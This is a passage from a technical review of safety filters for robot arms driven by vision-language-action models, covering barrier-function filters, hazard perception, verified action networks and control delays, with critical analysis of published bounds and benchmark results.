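| Filter | Parked, preferred side blocked | Parked, preferred side open | Time per step |
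|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mixture | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | about 80 ms |
| Most likely candidate only | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | not reported for this setting |
| Four separate corrections | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 237 to 351 ms |

No filter allowed a collision. Since the car needs a command every 100 milliseconds, four separate corrections would be too slow on the same computer. The candidates came from four separately trained parking policies, with weights from a hand-written formula, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a foundation model's output.

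The filter has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility. This problem couldn't appear in their simulation because the commands set the car's speed directly. The simulated car can go from 3 m/s to rest in one step, so it can end any feasible plan by standing still. A car with real brakes could run out of room to stop, like the gripper with the three-step horizon. If the obstacles are stationary and the model is accurate, requiring each plan to end at zero speed would fix this.

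### How much reward can the filter cost?

Jun and Joa also give a bound on how much the filter can reduce the policy's expected total reward:

loss ≤ √2 γ ε √δ / (1 − γ)²

The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The advantage bound ε limits how much better or worse one action can be than the policy's average. The quantity δ measures how much the action probabilities of the filtered and original policies differ. It is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state.

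With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of about 1,400. But if each reward is between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is useless here. It drops below 100 only if the divergence is less than about 0.00005.

Much of this looseness is avoidable. The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the loss through the advantages of the actions the filtered robot takes in the states it visits. Applying the lemma directly gives

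loss ≤ 2εD / (1 − γ)

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of actions. Since D is at most √(δ/2), the same numbers now allow a loss of about 14, which is informative.

More seriously, δ is infinite whenever the filter can output an action to which the original policy gives zero probability. For example, a projection may command a retreat when the policy only ever moves forward. δ is infinite even if the policy is a Gaussian mixture, which gives every action some probability density, because the filter returns a single trajectory and the divergence of a single point from a continuous distribution is infinite.

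In their derivation, Jun and Joa replace the point with a narrow Gaussian and let its width shrink to zero, which makes one term of the divergence grow without limit. That term is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't affect which one the filter selects. But the performance bound requires a finite δ, so it doesn't apply to their deterministic filter.

For a filter that corrects sampled actions, a team can instead use the share of actions the filter changes. If that share, weighted by the discount, is p, the lemma gives a loss of at most 2εp/(1 − γ). With p = 1% and ε = 1, this is 2 out of a possible 100. But ε may be much larger than 1, because a single correction can leave the robot stuck for the rest of the task. In the VLA test by Corsi and colleagues, the shield changed only 1.13% of actions, yet task success fell by 12 percentage points.

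### Verifying the part that chooses the action

FEARL, which Corsi and colleagues tested, does much of the checking before deployment by verifying only the small network that chooses the final action. The verifier accounts for every value the foundation model's output could take within its bounds, so a certificate doesn't depend on whether the model interprets the scene correctly.

Each verified property is a rule about a single action. The indoor robot measures 11 laser distances across the 180 degrees in front of it, and can turn left, turn right or drive forward. One of its five rules forbids driving forward when the three central distances are all at most 20 cm. In a simple two-dimensional playground, four rules forbid moving towards a nearby boundary. Ten rules forbid a four-legged outdoor robot from walking outwards when it is within 2 m of the edge of its area.

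| Test | Certified share of inputs | Verification time | Violation rate without shield | Task success without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0.0% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 1.3% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
| Indoor, VLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 2.7% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 1.6% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

With the shield, the violation rate was zero in every test. But the certified shares for the indoor robot are less impressive than they look, because the five rules together apply in less than 1% of the input volume. Each laser distance ranges from 0 to 3 m, so readings of 20 cm or less make up one fifteenth of the range. A rule that requires three such readings applies in 1/3,375 of the volume, and one that requires two applies in 1/225. Even a network that broke every rule would comply in the other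 99%. The verifier's permitted error, 0.5% of the certified volume, is about half the size of the region where the rules apply. The certified share within that region would be much more useful.

The rules also leave gaps. At a distance of 20 cm, the three central laser rays span about 12 cm, so a chair leg directly ahead may not trigger the rule against driving forward. If there are obstacles within 20 cm on both sides, the rules can forbid all three actions. The robot has no action for stopping or reversing, so no safe action is left. On the physical robot, the software replaces missing laser readings with 3 m, the value for a clear path, so a surface that doesn't reflect the laser back could look like open space.

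Corsi and colleagues run the shield only outside the certified regions, partly to save computation. For rules this simple, the shield just compares a few distances with a threshold, so it could check every action. This would also catch any verifier errors inside the certified regions.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Model needed | Computation | Horizon | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
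| Reachable sets from data (Hafez and colleagues) | Recorded motion, with bounds on noise and data gaps | 0.04 to 0.22 s per check | 3 to 10 steps | Previous safe plan, which must end in a stop |
| Predictive filter (Wabersich and Zeilinger) | Equations of motion with bounded error | One optimisation per step (about 80 ms in Jun and Joa's test) | 20 steps for the pendulum | Rest of the last feasible plan, then the terminal controller |
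| Stored stop (Römer and colleagues) | Arm's motion limits and tracking error, people's motion limits | 0.20 ms per check, 5 ms per trajectory | Until the arm has stopped | Last verified braking motion |
| Verified action network (Corsi and colleagues) | None for the action rules | Up to 55 minutes beforehand, a rule check during the task | One action | Another permitted action, if there is one |

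A stored stop seems the best choice for an arm that can stop quickly and stay where it is safely, because checking it takes little computation and testing it on the hardware is easy. A predictive filter is worth the extra computation when the robot can't simply stop, like a fixed-wing aircraft, or when it must steer around obstacles to stay safe. Recorded data can replace the equations of motion when no good model is available, but the team then has to justify the bounds on noise and data gaps. Rules about single actions can be added to any of these designs but can't replace the look-ahead, since an action can satisfy every rule and still leave the robot too little room to brake.

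## Locating hazards from cameras and instructions

The filters described so far take the hazard's position and shape as inputs. A robot in a kitchen has to get both from camera images. It also has to work out which objects are hazards, because an arm that avoids every object can't pick anything up. Mistakes at this stage violate assumption 2, that the modelled shapes contain the real robot and the real hazard.

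### From an instruction to an ellipsoid

AEGIS, the filter by Hu and colleagues, locates the hazard before the arm moves. It gives the instruction and a picture of the scene to GLM-4.5V, a vision-language model, and prompts it to name the single most critical obstacle by colour and type ("red milk carton"), preferably from a list prepared in advance. GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector (one that accepts free text instead of a fixed set of categories), then searches the image for that phrase. AEGIS keeps only the bounding box with the highest confidence.

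The next step turns the pixels in the box into points in space, using the depth reading at each pixel and the camera's known position. AEGIS merges the points from the main camera with those from a second depth sensor that views the scene from behind. This step depends on careful calibration. If a camera one metre from an object is aimed one degree off its recorded direction, all the object's points shift by about 17 mm, and no later step corrects the shift.

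Because the box also contains some background, AEGIS discards points outside the workspace, then the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud, and then all but the largest cluster. It fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points. The gripper has a fixed ellipsoid, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm. The filter places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and defines h as the signed distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid, so a positive h means the plane separates the two.

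The 20% rule removes stray background points, but it can also remove part of the obstacle. Suppose a wine bottle is 30 cm tall, with a body 20 cm high and 8 cm wide and a neck 2.4 cm wide. If the cameras view it from the side and sample it evenly, the rule deletes nearly 8 cm of the neck and about 2 cm at the base. The fitted ellipsoid extends beyond the remaining points but still leaves out the top 4 cm of the bottle, the part that a gripper passing overhead would hit first.

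### The theorem and the benchmark

Hu and colleagues' proof that the gripper won't collide with the obstacle assumes that the system assesses the hazard accurately, filters the points precisely and represents the whole obstacle, so that the two ellipsoids strictly enclose the gripper and the obstacle. It also requires h to be positive at the start and the barrier condition to hold at every moment. AEGIS's fitting step ensures only that the obstacle's ellipsoid encloses the points left after the earlier steps, and AEGIS doesn't check whether the ellipsoid encloses the obstacle itself.

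SafeLIBERO was built to test the system. It adapts LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which the arm rarely passes close to other objects. SafeLIBERO uses 16 tasks and adds an everyday object as an obstacle, either near the target (Level I) or directly in the arm's path (Level II). This gives 32 scenarios, each with 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision doesn't end an episode, so the arm can knock something over and still complete the task.

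Hu and colleagues ran the benchmark once with translation only and once with rotation as well. They explain on their project page that most tasks need only a grasp from above, so the translation-only version isolates how well the filter corrects position.

| Motion allowed | Tasks | Collision-free, without / with AEGIS | Task success, without / with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | All | 18.7% / 77.9% | 50.9% / 68.1% |
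| Translation only | Long | 12.8% / 79.6% | 35.8% / 43.8% |
| Translation and rotation | All | 17.1% / 68.9% | 57.8% / 67.5% |
| Translation and rotation | Long | 16.5% / 59.8% | 54.3% / 46.3% |

The filter raised task success on average, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. Success fell only on long tasks with full motion, where the filter's corrections can move the arm into positions not well covered by the VLA's training data.

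An independent run supports the full-motion figures. Agarwal adapted the AEGIS code and measured collisions in 30.75% of static episodes, compared with 31.1% in the original paper, and task success of 64.88%. The arm completed the task without a collision in only 49.75% of episodes. This figure matters more to anyone deciding whether to use the robot, but it can't be calculated from the original paper's separate percentages for collisions and task success.

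### Why the arm still collides

The theorem doesn't apply to episodes where one of its conditions fails. Hu and colleagues blame most of the remaining collisions on perception, including cases where the point filtering makes the obstacle appear too small.

Perception probably explains fewer of the collisions than they suggest. Their two settings use the same perception system, yet allowing rotation raised the collision rate from 22.1% to 31.1%, and from 20.4% to 40.2% on long tasks. Different movements can expose different perception errors, but the near doubling on long tasks suggests another cause as well.

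Collisions also occurred in tests that used better information about the obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrected π0.5's action chunks while the model was generating them. It took obstacle positions directly from the simulator, but the arm still collided in 17.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes. The method treats each obstacle as a sphere and uses a quick approximation of the clearance that can overestimate it, so these simplifications may have caused some of the collisions. *Your Model Already Knows* includes a baseline modelled on AEGIS that receives the obstacle's true outline in the image. This baseline collided in 20.8% of static episodes, averaged over the four task suites and two levels.

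The filters and counting rules differ, so subtracting one of these rates from another doesn't give the share of collisions caused by perception errors. The rates do suggest that many collisions would still happen with a perfect detector. AEGIS doesn't guard the forearm. It also doesn't guard an object held in the gripper, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider essential for Level II. Their comparison with AEGIS replaced the vision-language model with correct obstacle labels to reduce computation, so it can't show how often the model fails to name obstacles correctly.

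Identifying the hazard is also easier in SafeLIBERO than in a kitchen, because each scene has one designated obstacle and the list in the prompt can help the model name it. If a real table holds a glass and a vase, AEGIS guards only the one that the model names.

### What a positive h shows

Hu and colleagues plot h during an episode. It falls as the gripper approaches the obstacle but stays positive, which they take as evidence that the filter turns perception into physical safety. The filter calculates h from the same two estimated ellipsoids it uses to steer, so the plot shows that the solver kept those ellipsoids apart, but not that the gripper missed the real object.

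Suppose the real bottle extends 5 cm farther towards the gripper than its ellipsoid. The gripper can then touch the bottle while the logged value of h is still 5 cm. If the model named the milk carton instead of the bottle, the log records a safe distance from the carton even while the gripper is hitting the bottle.

Checking assumption 2 requires a measurement from outside the perception system. A simulator provides the true position of every object, so an engineer can calculate a second h from the true shapes and log it beside the first. The difference between the two values can also help the engineer choose a safety margin. On a physical robot, a separate camera can show whether the object moved, and a force sensor in the wrist can detect some contacts.

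### Reading the target from the VLA's attention

*Your Model Already Knows* takes the opposite approach to AEGIS. Its filter, KNOWS, identifies the object the VLA is reaching for and treats every other detected object as an obstacle. This avoids a slow call to a vision-language model, so KNOWS can update the target while the arm moves.

A VLA contains many attention heads, which set how strongly one piece of the input influences the calculation for another. KNOWS reads how much weight one of these heads gives to each patch of the camera image when the VLA calculates an action. To choose the head, the team ran π0.5 on four episodes, each from a different task, and recorded where every head placed its weight. Head 3 in layer 12 put the most weight on the object the arm was about to grasp or the place where it was about to put something down. The team used this head for all the other tasks.

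At each step, KNOWS adds up the weight on each object over the last few images and divides it by the object's area in those images, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object leads by a clear margin, KNOWS takes it as the target. Otherwise it treats everything as an obstacle, which is cautious but may keep the arm from grasping the object it needs. Confidently choosing the wrong target is more dangerous. If the glass leads by a clear margin, KNOWS stops treating it as an obstacle, and a VLA that is wrongly reaching for the glass could cause this error.

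The paper doesn't report how often the head picks the right object. The closest evidence comes from 80 long episodes in which the team recorded the head's attention without using it for control. Attention to the correct target early in the episode separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89, so a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. Attention to the destination, which was irrelevant at that stage, gave 0.55, close to the chance level of 0.5. The head therefore carries information about the task, but anyone who relies on it should measure how often it selects a hazard.

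The table compares KNOWS with the baseline that gets the true outline once, at the start. The figures are averages over the four task suites.

| | No filter | Obstacle fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, static obstacle | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Safe-success rate, static obstacle | 15.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Collisions, moving obstacle | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| Safe-success rate, moving obstacle | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

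KNOWS does slightly worse than the baseline when the obstacle stands still, but far better when it moves, because the baseline keeps avoiding the obstacle's old position. The paper reports a 43% improvement for moving obstacles, but this is a drop of 43 percentage points. KNOWS had its lowest safe-success rate, 24.0%, on long tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path, where the baseline reached 42.5%. The four episodes used to choose the head all came from another suite, so the head may be less reliable on long tasks, but the paper doesn't separate failures caused by wrong targets from those with other causes.

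Reading the attention takes only 0.8 ms. Most of the time goes to finding the objects in the image (19.3 ms), converting depth into positions (9.1 ms), scoring the target (9.4 ms) and solving the quadratic program (11.4 ms). The total averages 49.3 ms, barely within the 50 ms between commands, so some steps probably run late. The VLA needs another 30 ms per step on average, so the system can keep up only if the VLA calculates its next chunk in parallel. The team measured these times with the VLA on a second graphics card.

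KNOWS tests whether the gripper's ellipsoid and an obstacle's ellipsoid are apart by calculating

h = n·(c_R − c_O) − √(nᵀQ_R n) − √(nᵀQ_O n)

where n is a direction of length 1, c_R and c_O are the two centres, and Q_R and Q_O describe the shapes. The paper calls this a practical margin rather than a certificate, because it leaves out the exact position of the separating plane. That seems too cautious. If h is positive, the nearest edge of the gripper in direction n lies beyond the farthest edge of the obstacle, so a plane always fits between them. The weaker points are the shapes themselves and the low-level controller, which may not follow the filtered command exactly.

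### Turning an error bound into a margin

If a team knows how wrong the perception system can be, it can build that error into the barrier condition. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimated state is never more than ε from the true one. Their filter then requires

∇h·(f + gu) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −αh

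with h, f and g evaluated at the estimated state. L₁ limits how much ∇h·f and αh together can change per unit of error in the state, and L₂ does the same for ∇h·g. The extra term covers the worst case, so the ordinary barrier condition also holds at the true state. The term with ‖u‖ is there because an error in position is also an error in direction, which matters more when the robot moves fast. This term turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, a slightly harder type of problem that standard solvers can still handle.

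For the fingertip 5 cm from a sphere with a radius of 10 cm, with α = 2 per second, L₁ is 2 per second, from the αh term. L₂ is 10 per metre, because the direction away from the centre changes fastest at the surface, where it turns by 1/0.10 radians per metre of sideways movement. If the sphere's position may be wrong by 1 cm, the permitted speed straight towards it falls from 0.10 m/s to 0.073 m/s.

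An engineer could instead enlarge the sphere by 1 cm and keep the ordinary condition, which permits 0.08 m/s. This works if the robot measures the sphere once and keeps the result, as AEGIS does. If the estimate changes with every image, the enlarged sphere moves too and can suddenly overlap the fingertip. Dean and colleagues' condition still holds then, as long as each estimate is within ε of the truth. With ellipsoids, subtracting the margin from h is better than adding it to each semi-axis, because lengthening the semi-axes doesn't give the full margin in oblique directions.

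Dean and colleagues also calculate the largest error for which a permitted command always exists. For the fingertip next to the sphere, their formula gives 5 cm, half the sphere's radius, if commands can be any size. A sphere with a radius of 4 cm, closer to the size of a drinking glass, allows only 2 cm. When the error is large compared with the object, the filter can't determine which direction leads away from it, so small hazards need more accurate perception than large ones.

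They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that balances itself. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and tilt from a camera. With the assumed error bound ε set to 0.2, the robust filter kept the robot in its safe set, while an ordinary barrier filter let it leave. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound even in this controlled test. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later demonstrated the approach on a physical Segway with an onboard stereo camera.

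### When the detector misses the object

Even for the Segway, a bound on the largest error is hard to justify. Dean and colleagues note that machine-learning research usually studies average error, whereas the proof needs a bound for every state. One term in their error formula shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples near each state, so halving it everywhere takes four times as many examples. The team could cover a grid of positions and tilts for the Segway, but nobody can build a similar grid for every kind of kitchen object, in every light and behind every possible obstruction.

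*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that perception can also be much less accurate in some states than in others. A single error bound then has to be large enough for the worst states, which makes the robot needlessly cautious everywhere else.

An open-vocabulary detector may also miss the glass entirely. The filter then has no ellipsoid to enlarge and no constraint to enforce, so no value of ε helps. The theory by Dean and colleagues rules this out by assuming that every image determines the state uniquely. A glass hidden behind a cereal box violates that assumption, since the image is the same whether the glass is there or not.

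Conformal prediction can account for missed objects if the team includes them in its data. The team sets up scenes with known object positions and measures how far each estimated ellipsoid would have to grow to contain the whole object. If the detector misses the object, the required growth is infinite. With 99 scenes and a permitted failure rate of 5%, as in the earlier example, five misses are enough to make the margin infinite. A team that leaves out the misses will get a finite margin, but its claim covers only objects that the detector finds.

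The result holds only for new scenes that are exchangeable with the calibration scenes. AEGIS locates the obstacle before the arm moves, so the filter can't affect the error in that first estimate. This avoids the circular dependence that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues found. If a system keeps updating the obstacle's location while the arm moves, the filter can affect the error, because it changes how the arm moves and the arm can block the camera.

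*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) applies conformal prediction to an ordinary object detector on COCO, a large set of labelled photographs. The method adds the detector's boxes in order of confidence until together they should cover enough of the object. It aims to succeed on 90% of image-object pairs, so on a table with five hazards, the chance of failing on at least one could be as high as 50%. The failure rate could also be much higher than average for one type of object, such as clear glass. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) feeds calibrated obstacle regions into a safety controller, and its guarantee is also probabilistic.

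Much stronger bounds are possible when the hazard belongs to one well-studied category. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the estimated positions of a person's joints to 99.99% confidence. The regions it predicts for the person had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the ISO 13855 safety standard's model, which assumes people move at up to 2 metres per second. Standard conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration examples for 99.99% confidence. A team can collect that many for human poses but would struggle to do so for every object an instruction might involve.

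*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) models missed detections by assigning a probability of detecting an unsafe region from each relative position. It then derives bounds on safe travel from repeated measurements. Repetition helps most when the misses are independent. If a detector finds an object in 90% of images and its misses are independent, it will miss the object in three images in a row only once in a thousand cases. But a detector that misses a clear glass in one image will probably miss it in the next, since neither the glass nor the light has changed.

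A filter can rely less on object names if it treats every measured surface except the target as an obstacle. The arm then has less room to move, and the system still has to identify the target. Clear glass remains difficult because a depth camera may measure the surface behind it instead. For a task near glassware, the simplest solution may be to put the glasses in known positions.

### Hazards without a simple shape

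An ellipsoid can represent where a glass is but not whether its contents will spill. Whether sweets fall out of an open bag depends on how the bag folds and how the robot holds it, and no convenient set of numbers describes that state. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, learn both the state representation and the barrier from images.

Their method, LatentCBF, begins with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how z changes after an action. A person labels recorded images as safe or failed. From these labels, a second network learns a margin that is positive for safe states and negative for failures. Reinforcement learning then estimates Q(z, a), the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.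 The filter looks for the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

Q(z, a) − m ≥ λ(Q(z, a_safe) − m)

Here a_safe comes from a learned fallback policy, m is a small allowance for learning errors, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how early the filter intervenes. The filter tests up to 7,600 sampled actions in about 10 milliseconds and uses the fallback if none passes. It samples actions because Q isn't linear in the action, which rules out a quadratic program.

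When a network is trained only to separate safe images from failed ones, its output jumps abruptly between the two, so nearly all actions look equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues added a training penalty for steep changes, which reduced the largest jump between steps by 86% in a simulated driving task. They also took half of the training runs from the task policy, because reinforcement learning mostly tries cautious actions, which left Q unreliable for the actions that the task policy would propose.

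In the driving simulation, the smoother margin scored slightly better than the abrupt version on a combined accuracy measure, but it labelled about 7% of the true failure states as safe, compared with about 5% for the abrupt version. All 100 filtered runs were still safe, perhaps because the filter intervened before the car reached such states.

In a test on a physical arm, LatentCBF filtered the actions of a diffusion policy that had to lift an open bag of sweets. The policy's training data deliberately included unsafe grasps. Across 60 trials from three starting arrangements, the unfiltered policy spilled sweets 62% of the time and succeeded 38% of the time. A filter that switched fully to the fallback prevented every spill but left success at 38%, because the arm often stopped without lifting the bag. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%.

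Nakamura and colleagues state that the learned state, the learned motion and the approximations in reinforcement learning rule out a formal guarantee. The AEGIS theorem is valid, but it is hard to show that its conditions hold. For LatentCBF, nobody has shown that Q is a valid barrier even inside the world model, and the model may leave out details that affect whether sweets spill. LatentCBF also assumes that a failure is visible in the images, so it can't learn to avoid damage that the cameras don't show.

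Nakamura and colleagues prove a theorem about how smooth the value function is, but it doesn't establish safety. The theorem requires that nearby states don't move apart too quickly. With the discount of 0.995 used in the experiments, the distance between two states may grow by at most about 0.5% per step. They acknowledge that this condition may fail in a learned state space, and that contact between objects can make the bound weak.

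The evidence for safety therefore comes from the trials. If the 60 trials were independent, zero spills are consistent at 95% confidence with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. That rate may be acceptable for sweets, but for boiling water a team would need far more trials, or a hard limit on tilt and speed enforced by an ordinary barrier.

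## Covering the whole arm, moving hazards and control delays

An arm can break a glass that the cameras have located correctly. The filter may not constrain the forearm, the glass may move after the last measurement, or the motors may be too weak to carry out the correction. These failures concern assumptions 3 to 6: that the robot starts in the safe set, that a permitted action always exists, that the condition holds between updates, and that no command bypasses the filter.

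### Guarding the forearm and the held object

AEGIS guards only the gripper. Agarwal keeps AEGIS's barrier condition and most of its perception system, but uses five ellipsoids to guard more of the arm. Two cover the gripper and wrist, and three overlap along the forearm. The elbow and upper arm have none. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the quadratic program. All five constraints apply to the same command, so the filter can't protect the forearm by steering the gripper into an obstacle.

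The VLA's command specifies only the gripper's motion u, so the filter has to predict what the forearm will do. It calculates the smallest joint speeds that produce u, and from these the motion of each ellipsoid k:

motion of ellipsoid k = J_k J_ee⁺ u

J_ee converts joint speeds into gripper motion, J_ee⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, and J_k converts joint speeds into the motion of the ellipsoid. The simulated arm has seven joints but a gripper motion has only six components, so the elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. The arm's low-level controller determines that swing, which makes the prediction less reliable for the forearm than for the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering the joint speeds directly.

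On the static SafeLIBERO benchmark, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions from 31.31% to 25.19% of episodes. Even with the hazard's exact shape and motion known, collisions still occurred in 14.44% of episodes, down from 21.94% when only the gripper was guarded. The remaining collisions were milder, with a median push of 32.5 mm for the arm guarded by the five ellipsoids, while the unfiltered arm typically pushed the hazard 147.7 mm.

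Wilkinson and colleagues' system, VLPSA, covers the arm with several hundred points. It divides the workspace into cells and marks the occupied ones, rather than fitting a shape to each obstacle. It then calculates h by solving Poisson's equation, with h set to zero on every obstacle surface. In two dimensions, the solution looks like a membrane fastened at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. Each point on the arm then has its own barrier constraint.

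The calculation needs both a fine grid and fast updates. Updating a grid of 1 cm cells over a cube 2.4 m wide took 262 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 42 cm. Wilkinson and colleagues instead use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells around the task, and take the larger of the two h values at each point. This is safe because a coarse cell counts as occupied if any fine cell inside it is occupied. The combined update took 8.5 milliseconds.

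In the VLPSA paper's own comparison on SafeLIBERO, VLPSA collided in 8.8% of episodes and AEGIS in 27.0%. But VLPSA also completed fewer tasks (55.5% against 68.1%). Their safe-success rates, 52.1% for VLPSA and 54.4% for AEGIS, were too close to tell which method was better. On this benchmark, VLPSA's extra protection mostly led to unfinished tasks in place of collisions.

Protecting the held object seems to matter more here than protecting the forearm. VLPSA's collision rate rose by 14.5 percentage points without points on the held object, while Agarwal's method gained about six points from the extra links. However, the two protocols differ, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that SafeLIBERO's scenes mostly endanger the gripper rather than the rest of the arm. Still, Agarwal's five ellipsoids don't cover the held object, and a team could add it.

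### Following a hazard that moves

Agarwal built a second benchmark in which the hazard moves at 50 mm/s. The hazard travels a fixed distance and stops in the "escape" conditions, keeps moving back and forth in the "shuttle" condition, and circles with a radius of 25 mm in the "orbit" condition. Each condition has 624 episodes.

| Hazard motion | Collisions: no filter / AEGIS / Agarwal | Safe-success rate: no filter / AEGIS / Agarwal |
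|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49% / 22.76% / 21.15% | 14.74% / 51.60% / 52.40% |
| Escape, 50 mm | 72.76% / 42.47% / 25.32% | 23.88% / 39.42% / 44.07% |
| Escape, 150 mm | 53.04% / 40.22% / 24.52% | 39.58% / 37.50% / 49.04% |
| Escape, 300 mm | 45.99% / 29.17% / 22.44% | 42.15% / 46.63% / 56.41% |
| Shuttle, 300 mm | 59.62% / 41.67% / 36.54% | 37.18% / 43.91% / 51.92% |
| Orbit, 25 mm | 78.85% / 38.14% / 33.65% | 18.59% / 50.32% / 48.72% |
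| Average | 65.62% / 35.74% / 27.27% | 29.35% / 44.90% / 50.43% |

Agarwal's filter has a statistically significant advantage over AEGIS in collisions but not in safe success. If only episodes in which the robot itself touched the hazard count as collisions, the average collision rate fell from 53.85% without a filter to 13.17% with Agarwal's. The unfiltered arm collides less often when the hazard travels 300 mm away, probably because the hazard leaves the arm's path. The shuttle is harder for the filter because the hazard keeps coming back.

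The filter follows the hazard using optical flow, which tracks small patches of pixels from one image to the next. The ellipsoid's centre moves with the hazard, but its size and orientation stay fixed. The tracker converts image movement into a position by assuming that the hazard stays at its original height. If a camera looks down at 45 degrees and someone lifts the glass by 10 cm, the estimated centre is 10 cm too low and 10 cm too far from the camera.

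In the tests, running the detector again was hardly better than keeping the first position. With the 300 mm escape, the arm collided in 30.29% of episodes when the ellipsoid stayed in place, 30.13% with repeated detection and 22.44% with optical flow. The repeated detector accepted a new position only within 50 mm of the last accepted one. A hazard moving at 50 mm/s travels that far in a second, after which the system rejects correct detections. The system accepted at least one update in only 184 of 624 episodes.

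Updating the position more often didn't help either. The tracker normally measures every five control steps, or 250 milliseconds. The collision rate stayed between 22.76% and 24.84% for every interval from one step to 20, then rose to 28.37% at 40 steps and 29.97% at 80. Faster updates probably didn't help because the hazard moves only 12.5 mm in 250 milliseconds, much less than the tracker's position error of almost 50 mm at every interval. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 40 cm in that time, so movement between updates would be the larger source of error, and the benchmark provides little evidence about people.

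In the tests on the physical arm, someone carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. With the filter, the number of episodes with contact fell from 11 to 3, while the number of completed placements fell slightly, from 13 of 16 to 11.

### How long one command can last

The proof of forward invariance assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, so a held command needs its own check (assumption 5). Suppose the fingertip moves straight towards a stationary hazard at the highest permitted speed, αh. If it holds that speed for a time T, the clearance changes from h to

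h(1 − αT)

The held command is safe only if αT is at most 1. Starting from a clearance of 5 cm, this gives:

| α (per second) | Hold time | αT | Clearance after one hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 s | 0.5 | 2.5 cm |
| 10 | 0.1 s | 1 | 0 cm |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 5 | −20 cm |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 1 | 0 cm |

Agarwal uses α = 10 and filters each command just before the arm executes it, every 0.05 seconds, so the system passes this test for a stationary hazard. With the same α, filtering only the first command of a ten-action chunk and holding the result for half a second would drive the fingertip from 5 cm outside the hazard to 20 cm inside it. Reducing α to 2 would prevent this, but it would also limit the fingertip's approach speed to 0.10 m/s at 5 cm from the hazard.

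The time the VLA needs to calculate the next chunk can also lengthen a hold. In Agarwal's system, the call to the VLA takes 177 milliseconds on a laptop's integrated graphics processor, and the control loop stalls if it waits for the result. The effect depends on the low-level controller, so an engineer should test what it does during a stall. If it kept the last velocity, the hold would last about 0.23 seconds and αT would be 2.3. If it treats the command as a small displacement and stops after completing it, the stall does no harm.

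The simple rule works for a fingertip moving in a straight line, but points on a forearm move along arcs. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, give a condition that allows for this. With h positive on the safe side, it reads:

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη, with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The filter checks this once, at the start of each hold. The factor γ/T replaces α, which again gives the rule αT ≤ 1. The number η is a bound on how quickly ḣ can fall during the hold. For a point 0.4 m from a joint that turns at 1 radian per second, the curve of the path contributes 0.4 m/s² to η. The arc departs from a straight line by 0.5 mm over 0.05 seconds and by about 5 cm over 0.5 seconds. Breeden and colleagues prove that their margin is at most half as large as one based on how far the state can move during the hold.

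Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, predict h at the end of the hold and put the limit there:

h(end) ≥ h(now) − γ(h(now)) + δ

Here γ is an increasing function that never exceeds h inside the safe set, so h(end) is at least δ. The buffer δ must be at least the largest possible change in h during one hold, so that h can't drop below zero partway through. At a top speed of 0.5 m/s and a hold of 0.05 seconds, δ is 2.5 cm. That buffer is much larger than Breeden and colleagues would need for the forearm, but this method requires no derivatives and also works when the command is a force.

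A force may have too little effect within one hold, though. A fingertip that brakes at 1 m/s² for 0.05 seconds travels only 1.25 mm less than one that doesn't brake. The proof by Tan and colleagues assumes that a suitable command always exists, so for a heavy arm, h must still include the braking distance.

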